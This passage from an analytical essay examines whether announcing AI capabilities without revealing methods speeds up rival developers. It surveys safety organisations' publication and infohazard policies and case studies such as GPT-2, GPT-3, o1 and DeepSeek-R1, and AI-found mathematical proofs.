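A company that heard about GPT-3 in 2020 could reasonably conclude that it should train a bigger model. The right response to a new capability in 2026 is less clear, because the leader may have used more computation, a better algorithm, better data, more reinforcement learning or some combination of these. A rival that chooses the wrong approach may spend a great deal and still fall short. If Kaplan is right about the importance of algorithms, today's announcements reveal less about how to reproduce a capability than GPT-3's did, unless the leader also discloses how it trained the model.

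Companies appear to consider those details valuable. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that AI laboratories usually keep their training computation secret for competitive reasons. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who hesitated before publishing the company's loss figures because they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". In the evaluation group METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. These decisions show what the companies fear, but not whether rivals would have gained much.

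Disclosing how much computation a model's training took can also encourage rivals. On the day Kaplan's article appeared, Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, announced that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He accepted that publishing this hurt Anthropic's competitive position, but thought lawmakers needed to know it. California and New York use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for regulating advanced models, and Anthropic wants a threshold of 10²⁵.

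McCandlish's statement suggests that fewer machines may be enough, so a government or company with modest computing power could take it as proof of feasibility. Forum users noticed this within a day. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it bad news for proposed international agreements that would control AI by monitoring large computing clusters. Another user inferred that secret projects would be easier than people had assumed. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers most of the Claude models and that the strongest may have used more.

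McCandlish did not reveal the algorithms that make such efficient training possible. A developer that can afford 10²⁶ operations now has more reason to try, but it may spend years working out how Anthropic made that much compute sufficient.

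## How did safety researchers argue the point before 2023?

Before 2023, most safety researchers who argued for secrecy worried about publishing methods. Fewer asked whether a developer could speed up rivals just by showing them a result. Some proposals recommend both kinds of caution, but a reader could agree that a laboratory should withhold a new algorithm and still doubt that announcing a capability does much harm.

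In 2020, Branwen and Jones mainly forecast how large companies would react to GPT-3. Research organizations had the more practical problem of deciding what to publish.

### OpenAI expects to publish less

OpenAI started out promising openness. Willison compared versions of its mission statement and found that in 2018 OpenAI removed a line about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". That year it also adopted a Charter, a short statement of principles. Clark (2018), testifying to Congress for OpenAI on April 18, described the Charter as recently published.

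OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it published most of its research at the time, but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in the future. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. This clause is about research papers, so it mostly concerns methods. OpenAI did not explain how publishing would cause harm, and "safety and security" could refer to criminals as easily as to competing laboratories.

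In a separate clause of its Charter, OpenAI worried that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, could become a race that left too little time for precautions. This is a claim that the outcome is more dangerous if rivals succeed earlier. OpenAI did not claim anywhere in the Charter that hearing about a success would make rivals change direction.

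OpenAI also promised to stop competing with a careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI can keep this promise only if it knows how close the other project is, so the promise gives developers a reason to reveal their capabilities, at least to one another, even while they publish fewer methods.

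In the Charter, OpenAI also said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AI affects society, but a company at the cutting edge shows its rivals what is possible whenever it releases a product. OpenAI first publicly tested the publication clause in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in stages.

OpenAI has since made the gradual release of capabilities part of its case for safety. According to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, its 2026 principles endorse "iterative deployment" on the grounds that society needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability. This is an argument for showing results, which OpenAI could do while keeping its methods secret.

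### MIRI stops publishing by default

In November 2018 MIRI went much further than OpenAI in restricting publication. Its *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, much of it written by Nate Soares, who then led the institute, announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal. Staff would release a result only after explicitly deciding to, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

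MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about how an AI system could pursue a chosen goal. Soares thought the resulting ideas might also help people build more capable systems, and he used two comparisons to explain why this was hard to predict. Interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that tracks the largest possible error, makes results more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing a safety idea like it would not help anyone build dangerous AI sooner. Probability theory cannot sort photographs of cats by itself, but it was central to how researchers discovered modern machine learning. MIRI did not know which of the two its own ideas would resemble, and thought it might take years to find out.

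This argument about methods supports the claim that sharing an idea can help others succeed sooner, and assumes that their earlier success would be dangerous. It does not depend on attention, since Soares wrote that machine-learning researchers were not using MIRI's theories and that most outsiders would see no practical use for the new work. MIRI was also willing to say publicly that it had promising secret research, which would have been risky if large laboratories had been looking to it for ideas.

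Soares acknowledged that the argument for hiding abstract theory is weaker if AGI is close, because a new theory would have little time to influence how others build it. The worry about announcements is stronger in that case, so someone who believes the scaling hypothesis has less reason to hide theory and more reason to be careful about demonstrations.

Much of MIRI's case for secrecy had nothing to do with rivals. Its researchers had noticed that they avoided certain ideas because they had not yet worked out whether those ideas could be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Secrecy also saved them time explaining half-formed ideas. *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) shared the announcement on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, where the highest-rated reply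 was about focus. The policy is therefore only weak evidence that MIRI believed its results were dangerous.

MIRI listed the main objections to keeping its research private and expected the drawbacks to be substantial. It would have more trouble recruiting and assessing researchers, getting useful outside criticism, and showing donors that its work was worth funding. Other safety researchers would be unable to build on its ideas, and some might waste time rediscovering them.

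MIRI later decided that this research had not succeeded. In 2024 it shifted its main effort to warning governments and the public about advanced AI, although it had said in 2018 that outreach was not its job. MIRI now depends on attracting attention to what AI may become able to do, but the change doesn't show that the secrecy was a mistake.

### Kosoy asks for shared rules

On September 21, 2020, Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), asked her colleagues for a common policy on information hazards, or "infohazards". She pointed out that organizations might have their own policies but, as far as she knew, were not discussing or coordinating them. Each could behave sensibly and still contribute to a bad result for everyone.

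Kosoy allowed that a result could be worth publishing even if it brought powerful AI closer, because it might also improve the odds that the AI turns out well. She expected the case for secrecy to become stronger once a single group might be able to build safe AGI alone. Until then, she thought, safety researchers need one another's results and should publish most of them.

In the discussion that followed, one participant proposed that researchers should publish a result only if it adds more alignment progress per unit of capability progress than the average piece of future research. This rule applies if the outcome depends on whether alignment research reaches some required level before capabilities do.

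Kosoy replied that this rule can fail for researchers whose own work is much better than average. Suppose the rest of the world produces 10 units of capability and 1 unit of alignment a year, and a safety group adds another unit of alignment and no capability. One year the group also gets an unusual result worth 10 units of capability and 1.2 of alignment. Its ratio of alignment to capability is better than the rest of the world's, so under the rule the group should publish. But publishing shortens the remaining time by a year, in which the world and the group together would have produced 2 units of alignment. Publishing therefore adds 1.2 units of alignment and loses 2. The group should have compared the result with all future research, including its own.

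The same reasoning gives a demanding test for announcements that withhold the method. Such an announcement may speed up capabilities by encouraging rivals, but it contributes nothing directly to alignment. It passes only if it leads other people to do enough extra safety work, or take enough extra care, to make up for the lost time.

Kosoy suggested judging how dangerous a research result is by how much progress it makes on something that powerful AI still lacks, how practical it is and how surprising it is. By these criteria, an unexpected method that works would be more dangerous than an abstract combination of familiar ideas. The criteria are meant for research results, but surprise can also be used to judge announcements. Kosoy noted that a list of what powerful AI still lacks might itself be hazardous.

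Another participant came closer to Bostrom's idea of an attention hazard, suggesting that a researcher could publish a mildly risky result without advertising it, or under a pseudonym, because so many AI papers appear that some public results remain almost unknown. Someone else objected that software for comparing writing styles might later unmask the author and draw more attention to the paper. Either way, the method is available to anyone who looks for it, and the only protection is that few people will.

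Kosoy also faced the objection that rules written by safety researchers alone would make other AI researchers defensive, and that the wider field should help write them. She answered that she wanted guidelines for alignment researchers' own work, and that researchers in the wider field were the very people she wanted to keep dangerous results from.

Some of the disagreement about publication came from borrowing the rules of computer security, where researchers often publish software flaws so that companies and users can protect themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that we can't assume publication favors defenders in AI as it often does in security. They do not conclude that publishing AI research is generally harmful. They argue that the balance between helping attackers and helping defenders varies between fields and depends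 partly on how likely outsiders are to make the same discovery independently.

### Conjecture treats its own interest as a hazard

Conjecture, an AI safety startup, wrote the most detailed of these policies. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, published on July 29, 2022, is meant to contain any information that speeds up the arrival of AGI. Examples include code, techniques and theories for training neural networks faster. The policy also covers telling outsiders that Conjecture has used a published technique to train networks faster, or even that it is interested in doing so.

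Conjecture said it included these last two because they attract attention to harmful ideas. This is a clear statement of the claim that news can redirect rivals' effort even when they learn nothing about methods. Revealing an interest in a published technique is an attention hazard in Bostrom's strict sense. Revealing that the technique worked also shows that it is feasible.

Conjecture gave no evidence that anyone would react. Knowing that a startup is interested in a published technique may not much help a large laboratory that already reads the same papers. News that a startup had succeeded might matter more, if Zhang's finding about weak competitors in the drug industry also holds for AI.

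Conjecture's policy has three levels of secrecy. Only individuals named in a document may know about a secret project. Members of specified groups, such as another safety organization, may know about a private one. Anyone may know about a public project, though Conjecture asked staff to use discretion even then, noting that posting on a forum is different from issuing a press release. Any new project that might conceivably improve capabilities starts as secret. Anyone who deliberately breaks the rules is to be dismissed, including senior managers.

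Conjecture restricted information inside the company because many people cannot reliably keep a secret. If each of 30 employees independently has a 99 percent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, there is a 74 percent chance that all of them will. That falls to 21 percent if each employee's chance is 95 percent, and to 4 percent if it is 90 percent.

The policy also tries to keep silence from becoming a clue, as it did when it exposed the American bomb project to Flerov. Conjecture advised staff to talk about other work and usually avoid suggesting that dangerous secrets exist. But it also wanted them to answer honestly if asked directly, and it had just made public that it had a system for keeping such secrets. Outsiders could therefore infer that Conjecture expected to find something worth hiding, but not what it was.

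Readers' objections were mostly practical. One, from the organization that runs LessWrong, told Conjecture that consulting outside experts could stretch a decision from days to months. He also worried that only the chief executive would know every secret and so would have nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with. Another reader noticed that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it, because all of them have to agree. If each of ten people has an independent 90 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten do is about 35 percent. A third asked how to convince a friend that powerful AI might arrive soon, since the most persuasive evidence might be what people had to hide under the policy.

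A researcher who had worked at Conjecture later argued that worrying about infohazards encourages a mistaken belief that a few brilliant people drive scientific progress. If many groups are working on similar ideas, one group's secrecy delays the field very little. This objection is strongest against hiding methods that others are about to find, but it also applies to hiding a success that several groups are about to match.

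### Should safety researchers try to slow AI down?

By 2022 the discussion had widened from what safety researchers should publish to whether they should try to slow down everyone else. That year Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave reasons to be cautious about trying in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* In Grace's later summary, efforts by safety advocates would mostly slow the United States and the more careful companies, so less careful developers would win. His other reasons were that a worldwide agreement would be very hard to reach, and that safety advocates who campaigned against AI research could lose the friendship of AI developers, which they need if laboratories are to take safety seriously.

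If Alexander's first reason applies to announcements, a careful company that hides its successes could lose customers, investors and recruits to a competitor that advertises. The field might then move slightly more slowly, but under worse leadership.

Grace (2022) answered these and other objections in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published that December. She tentatively guessed that people should try to slow AI soon, but her main complaint was that safety researchers had dismissed the idea without thinking it through. She thought campaigns for caution would hardly betray AI researchers, many of whom were worried themselves, and that people outside the AI safety community could run them anyway. Alexander was not sure that Grace really disagreed with him.

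Most of the essay is about the third claim, that rivals' earlier success is dangerous. Grace argued that even a delay of a couple of years could be worth a lot, because safety research would continue and public opinion and international relations might improve. She also gave the opposing case, that safety work may be more productive when researchers can study more advanced systems, so it might be better to save any slowdown for later. Faster progress now might also make later progress smoother and less surprising. Grace knew of no decisive analysis of these arguments and thought either side could be right.

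Some of her suggestions are about sharing methods and others are about revealing results. She proposed that laboratories publish less research that helps their competitors. She also imagined a journal that would check a result and announce that it exists, but keep the details secret. She compared this with Szilard's plan for nuclear research. Such a journal would protect methods, but it would also give every competitor credible evidence that the result is possible. If rivals mainly lack confidence, that could be worse than saying nothing.

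Grace also recommended compelling demonstrations of AI's risks, to make the public and governments more cautious. A demonstration that an AI system can do something dangerous usually also shows that it can do something impressive, so it could slow the field or speed it up, depending on who sees it and what they conclude. Grace did not work out how these effects would balance.

### Grace's race games

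Grace used simple games to question whether developers really have to race. In an ordinary arms race, two players each decide whether to build weapons. A player who builds gives up one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. Each player is better off building, whatever the other does.

In the AI version, building by either player also carries a 50 percent chance of a disaster that costs both players ten units. A player who builds alone now loses one unit on average, because the possible gain of ten and loss of ten cancel out, leaving the cost of building. If both build, each loses six on average. A player who refrains while the other builds loses ten whether or not the disaster happens. Each player therefore does best by making the same choice as the other.

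With these payoffs, both players should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45 percent and never build if it is above 90 percent. Between those figures, each does best by copying the other.

Announcements matter most in this middle range. A player who learns that the other is building gains a reason to build, although neither the technology nor its danger has changed. A demonstration of danger could have the opposite effect. If it raises both players' estimates of the chance of disaster from 40 to 50 percent, neither has a reason to build as long as the other refrains. Grace made up the payoffs, and she noted that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of the research, so these percentages are not estimates for the real world.

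Grace also built a more detailed model in which two developers divide their effort between safety and speed. In one example, the rival spends nothing on safety, and a developer that spends everything on it gives up a 50 percent chance of finishing first. She found that the developer should still spend everything on safety, because half of its safety work also benefits the rival, and a rival's victory with some safety is better than its own victory with none. This result depends on the safety research reaching the rival, so the example supports openness about safety methods even if secrecy about capabilities is wise.

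Grace had historical evidence that competitors don't always rush toward a valuable discovery, even after it is published. In 1928, Alexander Fleming noticed that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year around 1930. But AI companies watch one another much more closely than drugmakers watched Fleming.

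### Did a safety method make AI more attractive?

One dispute before 2023 was about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that safety researchers had already published. RLHF trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Its developers saw it as alignment research, but it also made language models more useful and so easier to sell. Critics thought it had brought more money into AI and shortened the time until advanced AI.

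Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, defended the work in January 2023. He argued that it had so far contributed little to companies' revenue, because training models to imitate good answers worked almost as well. He also argued that other researchers would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He didn't think all RLHF research was automatically good for safety.

Christiano also argued that holding back RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer. Progress might have been slower at first, but it would have sped up abruptly once people realized their mistake. This argument is partly about visibility, so it also applies to announcements. If the public and rival companies will eventually discover what AI can do, hiding it may replace a gradual reaction with a sudden one. The argument depends on how large the eventual reaction would be and whether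 safety researchers could use the extra time well.

### Anthropic holds back Claude

Two companies faced decisions of this kind in 2022, and both described them the following March. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) distinguishes methods from results unusually clearly. Anthropic generally did not publish research that makes AI more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. It also aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", even when it published nothing about how they worked.

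Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude only after the gap between the model and the best publicly available AI had narrowed. On this reasoning, the harm from a demonstration depends on how far it goes beyond what people have already seen.

As a precaution against speeding up rivals, Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in spring 2022 depends on all three claims. It probably achieved a modest delay at most. If a public Claude would have caused a reaction similar to the one that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, Anthropic delayed that reaction by six to nine months, or less if Claude would have needed more work before release. Restraint by one company is also a weak precaution because a competitor can demonstrate the capability instead, as OpenAI did.

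Some readers doubted that other public models had caught up with Claude by the time Anthropic released it. One wrote on the LessWrong page for *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* that Claude seemed better than anything else the public could use, even though an Anthropic employee had described the company's strategy as staying near the front of the field without leading it. The reader suggested that other laboratories might have had equally good models in private. If so, those laboratories would have learned little from the release, though it could still have influenced investors and the public. The reader also feared that competition between OpenAI and Anthropic was adding to hype and progress.

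Anthropic has since changed its practice and now sells models at the frontier. McCandlish has said that some of those released in 2026 advanced it. People who dealt with the company in its early years disagree about whether its leaders ever gave the impression that they would avoid advancing the frontier. Anthropic still defends RLHF as safety research, noting that several of its later safety techniques would have been impossible without it.

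### OpenAI forecasts the effect of GPT-4

OpenAI went further than Anthropic by trying to predict how much a release would speed up others. The *GPT-4 System Card*, released with the model in March 2023, uses "acceleration risk" for three related dangers: racing that lowers safety standards, the spread of bad norms and shorter AI timelines. OpenAI gave this risk as one reason it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch.

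OpenAI recruited forecasters, chosen for their record in forecasting competitions, and asked how changes to the timing, publicity and commercial terms of GPT-4's release would affect measurable signs of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would publicizing GPT-4 less prominently than GPT-3. These questions concerned what OpenAI showed, when, and how prominently, so the exercise was much more about demonstrations than methods.

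OpenAI released GPT-4 without the further delay. It did not explain why, and it is unclear whether the forecasts affected the earlier wait. Critics on LessWrong thought OpenAI's actions did not match the concern it had expressed about racing. But the forecasters estimated only one downside of release. OpenAI also had to consider the benefits to users, what it could learn from having the model in use, and the possibility that a longer delay would let a competitor go first.

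OpenAI had also learned from recent releases that quiet publicity can do little to limit acceleration, particularly when a new capability is easy to use. It did not name the releases, but readers took this as a reference to ChatGPT. OpenAI had introduced ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, and customers were already using the kind of model behind it. The attention came largely from people trying it and telling others, and a company can't prevent that with a modest announcement when a product surprises its users.

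The forecasting was part of a wider OpenAI study, which concluded that GPT-4 was most likely to have an international effect by increasing demand for competing products in other countries. That demand would bring a rival customers and money, which could help it even if its researchers had learned nothing new about what was possible.

OpenAI called its approach to forecasting acceleration experimental. The system card contains no probabilities and does not specify how much acceleration the forecasters expected from an on-schedule release, so outsiders cannot compare their predictions with what rivals later did.

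## Have AI rivals caught up faster after announcements that withheld the method?

Rivals have taken between four hours and two years to match new AI results. Most of these gaps are poor evidence of the announcement's effect, because either the leader had published much of the method or the rival was already working on the same thing. In the clearest case of redirected effort, OpenAI says it took up a famous mathematics problem in September 2026 partly because of a rumor. There is less evidence that news made a rival succeed sooner, and much of it is one researcher's estimate that GPT-3 saved Google and DeepMind about six months.

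| Result | What others learned | What the developer held back | Time until others matched it | Had they started earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Samples, scores, design, source of the training text | Full model, training code, training text | About 6 months | The students who copied it had not |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Scores, design, training settings | Model, training code | 7 months to a better model, 23 to a deliberate copy | DeepMind had |
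| o1, September 2024 | Scores, general approach, a few examples of its reasoning | Algorithm, model size, most of the reasoning | 10 weeks to a preview, 4 months to a full model | DeepSeek had done related work |
| Proof about the Euler equations, August 2026 | An inaccurate rumor | The proof | 4 days from the rumor to a proof of a harder problem | Disputed |
| Proof of VP ≠ VNP, November 2026 | The whole proof | The model that found it | About 4 hours | Almost certainly |

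### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2 on February 14 as a model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had trained it simply to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Citing the danger of malicious use, the company withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model and released a much smaller one. It then released larger versions in stages until November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explains that the pauses between releases gave OpenAI time to analyze risks and benefits as the models grew.

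OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 described the model's design and explained that its training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Anyone who wanted to copy the model still lacked the training code, the cleaned text and some of the settings.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich who had never worked with this type of network, trained his own version that April and May. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), he estimates that he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800. The full cost was much higher, but Google lent him the machines for free, including a cluster that he considered more powerful than OpenAI's. He had to guess how OpenAI had joined separate texts and how it had adjusted the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step.

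It is doubtful that Leahy matched GPT-2. In his *Addendum*, he admits that his model was not identical to OpenAI's and that he had let his training and test data mix, which makes a model look better than it is. He had planned to release the model on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but decided against it.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had a clearer success in August, though neither had worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, reports that their version predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the standard datasets and puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. The students reused most of the settings from Grover, a similar model whose code another research group had already published. They never learned exactly how OpenAI had cleaned its text, and OpenAI did not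 answer their questions. According to DeepLearning.AI's *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model.

These replications support the claim that news redirects effort, since Leahy probably would not have spent two months on a language model if he had never heard of GPT-2. But OpenAI's refusal to release the model was also part of the motivation. Gokaslan and Cohen wanted to give other researchers the model that OpenAI was withholding, and to show that withholding it offered little protection. If OpenAI had released everything in February, they would have had no reason to build a copy.

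The students were also in no position to overtake OpenAI, but companies were. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August. One came from the chipmaker Nvidia, whose researchers wrote that they had focused on designs similar to GPT-2's. Nvidia used a published method, so its success does not show what an announcement that withheld the method would have done.

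### Who caught up with GPT-3?

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Ben Cottier, Rethink Priorities, 2022) studies how rivals catch up in AI by examining GPT-3 and eight similar models. Cottier spent about 500 hours on the project and interviewed or wrote to about 30 experts. He counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it was a neural network trained to predict text, used all its parameters for every input, and took at least 10²³ operations to train.

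By Cottier's count, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper. Meta took 23 months to produce OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3. Both companies took longer than Jones had feared in 2020.

The length of the gap between GPT-3 and Gopher depends on which dates one compares. DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020 but did not publish a paper on it for another year. Cottier thinks it could have published nine months sooner. He estimates that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 around October 2019, seven months before its paper, and could have published four months sooner. The gap is therefore about 7 months from OpenAI's paper to DeepMind's finished model, 14 months from one finished model to the other, and 18 months from paper to paper. Only the first measures how long DeepMind took after the public news, and outsiders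 could not have calculated it until DeepMind published.

Both delays seem to have been partly deliberate. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that DeepMind withheld the model and its code to limit the spread of things that could cause harm. Cottier suspects the paper was late for the same reason. He believes both delays slowed the spread of such models significantly, but he did not estimate by how much.

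### Did the news about GPT-3 save rivals time?

Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers to build a model like GPT-3, but had not realized how useful such models would be or how predictably they would improve with size. If he is right, GPT-3 influenced them mainly by showing that such a model was feasible. His best guess is that it sped up their work on large language models by six months, with a 90 percent chance that it was between one and 18 months.

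To get there, he first asked how much earlier GPT-3 had appeared than experts would have expected, and combined three answers:

- The trend in computation used to train AI models would have reached GPT-3's level about 25 months later. He gave this a weight of 30 percent.
- Developers often train models with ten times as much computation as the trend. Allowing for that, GPT-3 was only about two months early. He gave this 50 percent.
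- One researcher thought GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories toward larger models about a year sooner than they would have gone otherwise. He gave this 20 percent.

The weighted average is 11 months. He reduced it to six after considering other evidence, including a comment from Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, who found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising. The average is sensitive to his weights, because the first answer alone would give 25 months and the second would give two.

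The testimony from inside DeepMind may be more informative than the arithmetic. Irving told Cottier that colleagues had begun scaling up language models soon after he joined from OpenAI in October 2019, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". That is good evidence for the first claim, that announcements redirect effort, though Irving did not specify whether the push came from the paper, the publicity or what DeepMind had heard beforehand.

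Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3 first among the factors that helped developers build such models but weren't essential, ahead of donated computing power and free software. But he was very uncertain whether the excitement had influenced any particular leading company. The ranking is best read as a judgment about the whole field, including academic groups and smaller companies.

Branwen noticed that the publicity came well after the paper, which ought to help separate their effects. OpenAI made the paper deliberately dull and skipped its usual blog post. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 percent of their eventual peak for over six weeks, then shot up in July 2020 when early users showed the model writing computer code. GPT-3 made up a larger share of searches in China than anywhere else, with South Korea second and the United States seventeenth. The South Korean company Naver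 was the first to announce a GPT-3-like model, a year after the paper. South Korea's high ranking and Naver's announcement may be a coincidence, and China's ranking is hard to interpret because the government blocks Google.

OpenAI's paper included GPT-3's design and training settings, and the developers of the other models in the study published theirs too. Cottier estimates that knowing all the settings saves about 8 percent of the computation needed to copy such a model. He also estimates that the lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, by two months, but delayed Meta, a stronger rival, by only two weeks.

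### What did o1 teach DeepSeek?

OpenAI held back more when it released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length in writing before it answers (a "reasoning model"), on September 12, 2024. On a difficult American high-school mathematics exam, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 12 percent for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason, and that scores rose with more of this training and with more time to think. It did not publish the algorithm or the model's size. It showed users only a summary of the reasoning, and said this was partly for competitive advantage.

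The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model 69 days later, on November 20. It released the full model, DeepSeek-R1, as a free download with a detailed paper on January 20, 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 percent on the same exam, against 79.2 percent for the finished version of o1.

DeepSeek had a head start. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it published a paper on mathematical reasoning that introduced GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1. Journalists had also been reporting on OpenAI's project since November 2023, so rivals already knew OpenAI was working on something similar when the announcement confirmed that it had worked.

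In the R1 paper, DeepSeek credited OpenAI with being the first to improve a model by letting it reason longer. DeepSeek also described two approaches that had failed for it: grading every step of the model's reasoning, and searching systematically through many possible next steps. The approach that worked mainly rewarded correct final answers. If DeepSeek tried the other two after OpenAI announced o1 in September, the announcement had not revealed which method to use. It could still have given DeepSeek a reason to keep going after those failures, as in Malueg and Tsutsui's model of firms that grow discouraged. DeepSeek did not date the attempts, so this remains a guess.

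Reasoning training was cheap for a company that already had a good base model. DeepSeek later put the computing cost of R1's reasoning training at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the underlying model. Neither figure includes salaries or earlier experiments. At that price, a developer with a good base model needs little more than a reason to try, so news of a rival's success could matter a great deal. But DeepSeek could also easily have afforded to try without any news.

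In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek replied in a later version of its paper that it had not done so deliberately, though the web pages it trained on included text that OpenAI's models had written. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it from the product. But if other outputs helped, part of DeepSeek's speed came from access to OpenAI's models rather than from hearing that o1 worked.

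The Chinese company Alibaba also released a preview of a reasoning model in late November, Google released one in December, and another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, announced one on the same day as R1. One would expect so many releases in four months if o1 had set off a rush, but also if everyone had been reading the same research.

OpenAI's o1 plausibly made DeepSeek more confident and gave it a target, but nobody outside DeepSeek can tell whether that saved the company a week or half a year.

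### A rumor was enough

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations is a better test in one respect, because the company has said when it heard the rumor that prompted the work and what it did next. The rumor, that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, was wrong. OpenAI later learned that Buckmaster and Alpöge had settled only a version of a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Four days after OpenAI heard the rumor, its agents had a proof for Navier–Stokes.

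A false report that a problem had been solved helped bring about a real solution. OpenAI later found a proof, which it cannot have learned from Buckmaster and Alpöge because they did not have one.

The rumor redirected a lot of computing power. OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working at once in the group that found the proof, and executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios. Across all the problems they tried, the agents wrote about 300 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces. Willison calculates that this much output from GPT-6 Astra would have cost a customer $15 million at public prices, and Live Science reports that OpenAI gave the same figure. At that rate, the tokens written for Navier–Stokes would have cost $6.5 million.

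It is less clear that the rumor saved much time. OpenAI's new model was already doing so well that the company would probably have tried it on famous problems within weeks anyway.

OpenAI may also have had more to go on than the rumor. It says it gave separate groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, two of which allow an outside force. It says it concentrated on Navier–Stokes only after nearly 100 agents had solved an Euler problem without such a force, in about 50 hours. If so, OpenAI decided where to look based on its own results. Buckmaster suspects that it was guided by information about his and Alpöge's approach. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method to theirs, although its Euler proof was completely different. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician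 at OpenAI, denied that their work had influenced the company's.

The pair had also been using OpenAI's software for their research. OpenAI says that nobody there looked at the pair's data, but that it cannot rule out that anonymized data from their use helped improve its models.

Willison compares the episode to computer security, where a rumor of an unpatched flaw can now be enough for someone to find it by having AI agents search for it. The comparison suggests that automated research makes rumors more useful to rivals. A company that once had to recruit a team and wait months to test a rumor can now do so in days, and loses little if the rumor is false.

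### Why a short gap proves little

A very short gap between an announcement and a rival's result is usually evidence that the first did not cause the second. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture P ≠ NP, about four hours apart on November 24, Beijing time. The proofs share some ideas but differ at key points. OpenAI is very unlikely to have started after seeing Anthropic's proof, since its agents needed 88 hours to find an earlier proof, on Navier–Stokes, and another 17 to put it into a form that a computer could check. OpenAI may have hurried to publish after seeing Anthropic's proof, or one company may have heard weeks earlier what the other was doing. Neither has given a start date, so it is unclear whether news of one company's work influenced the other.

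The same reasoning gives a rough test for language models. Meta needed 78 days to produce OPT-175B, including 33 days of training, so a rival that presents a comparable model a month after an announcement had almost certainly begun before it. Naver took a year, which left plenty of time to begin after the announcement, but it may have begun earlier.

Similar results can also come from a shared cause. In July 2026, two teams posted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography three hours and 18 minutes apart, according to UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*. Neither had copied the other. Scientific American reports that researchers from both teams had heard the question at the same institute earlier that month, and that both teams credited the same newly released OpenAI model with the central idea. AI companies often share causes like these because they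 read the same papers and buy the same chips.

Short gaps can also occur by chance. If two laboratories each reach a capability at a random time within the same two years, and neither learns anything from the other, there is a 31 percent chance that they finish within four months of each other. With six laboratories, the chance that the second finishes within four months of the first is 67 percent. A gap like the one between o1 and R1 would therefore be unremarkable when many laboratories are competing, even if nobody announced anything.

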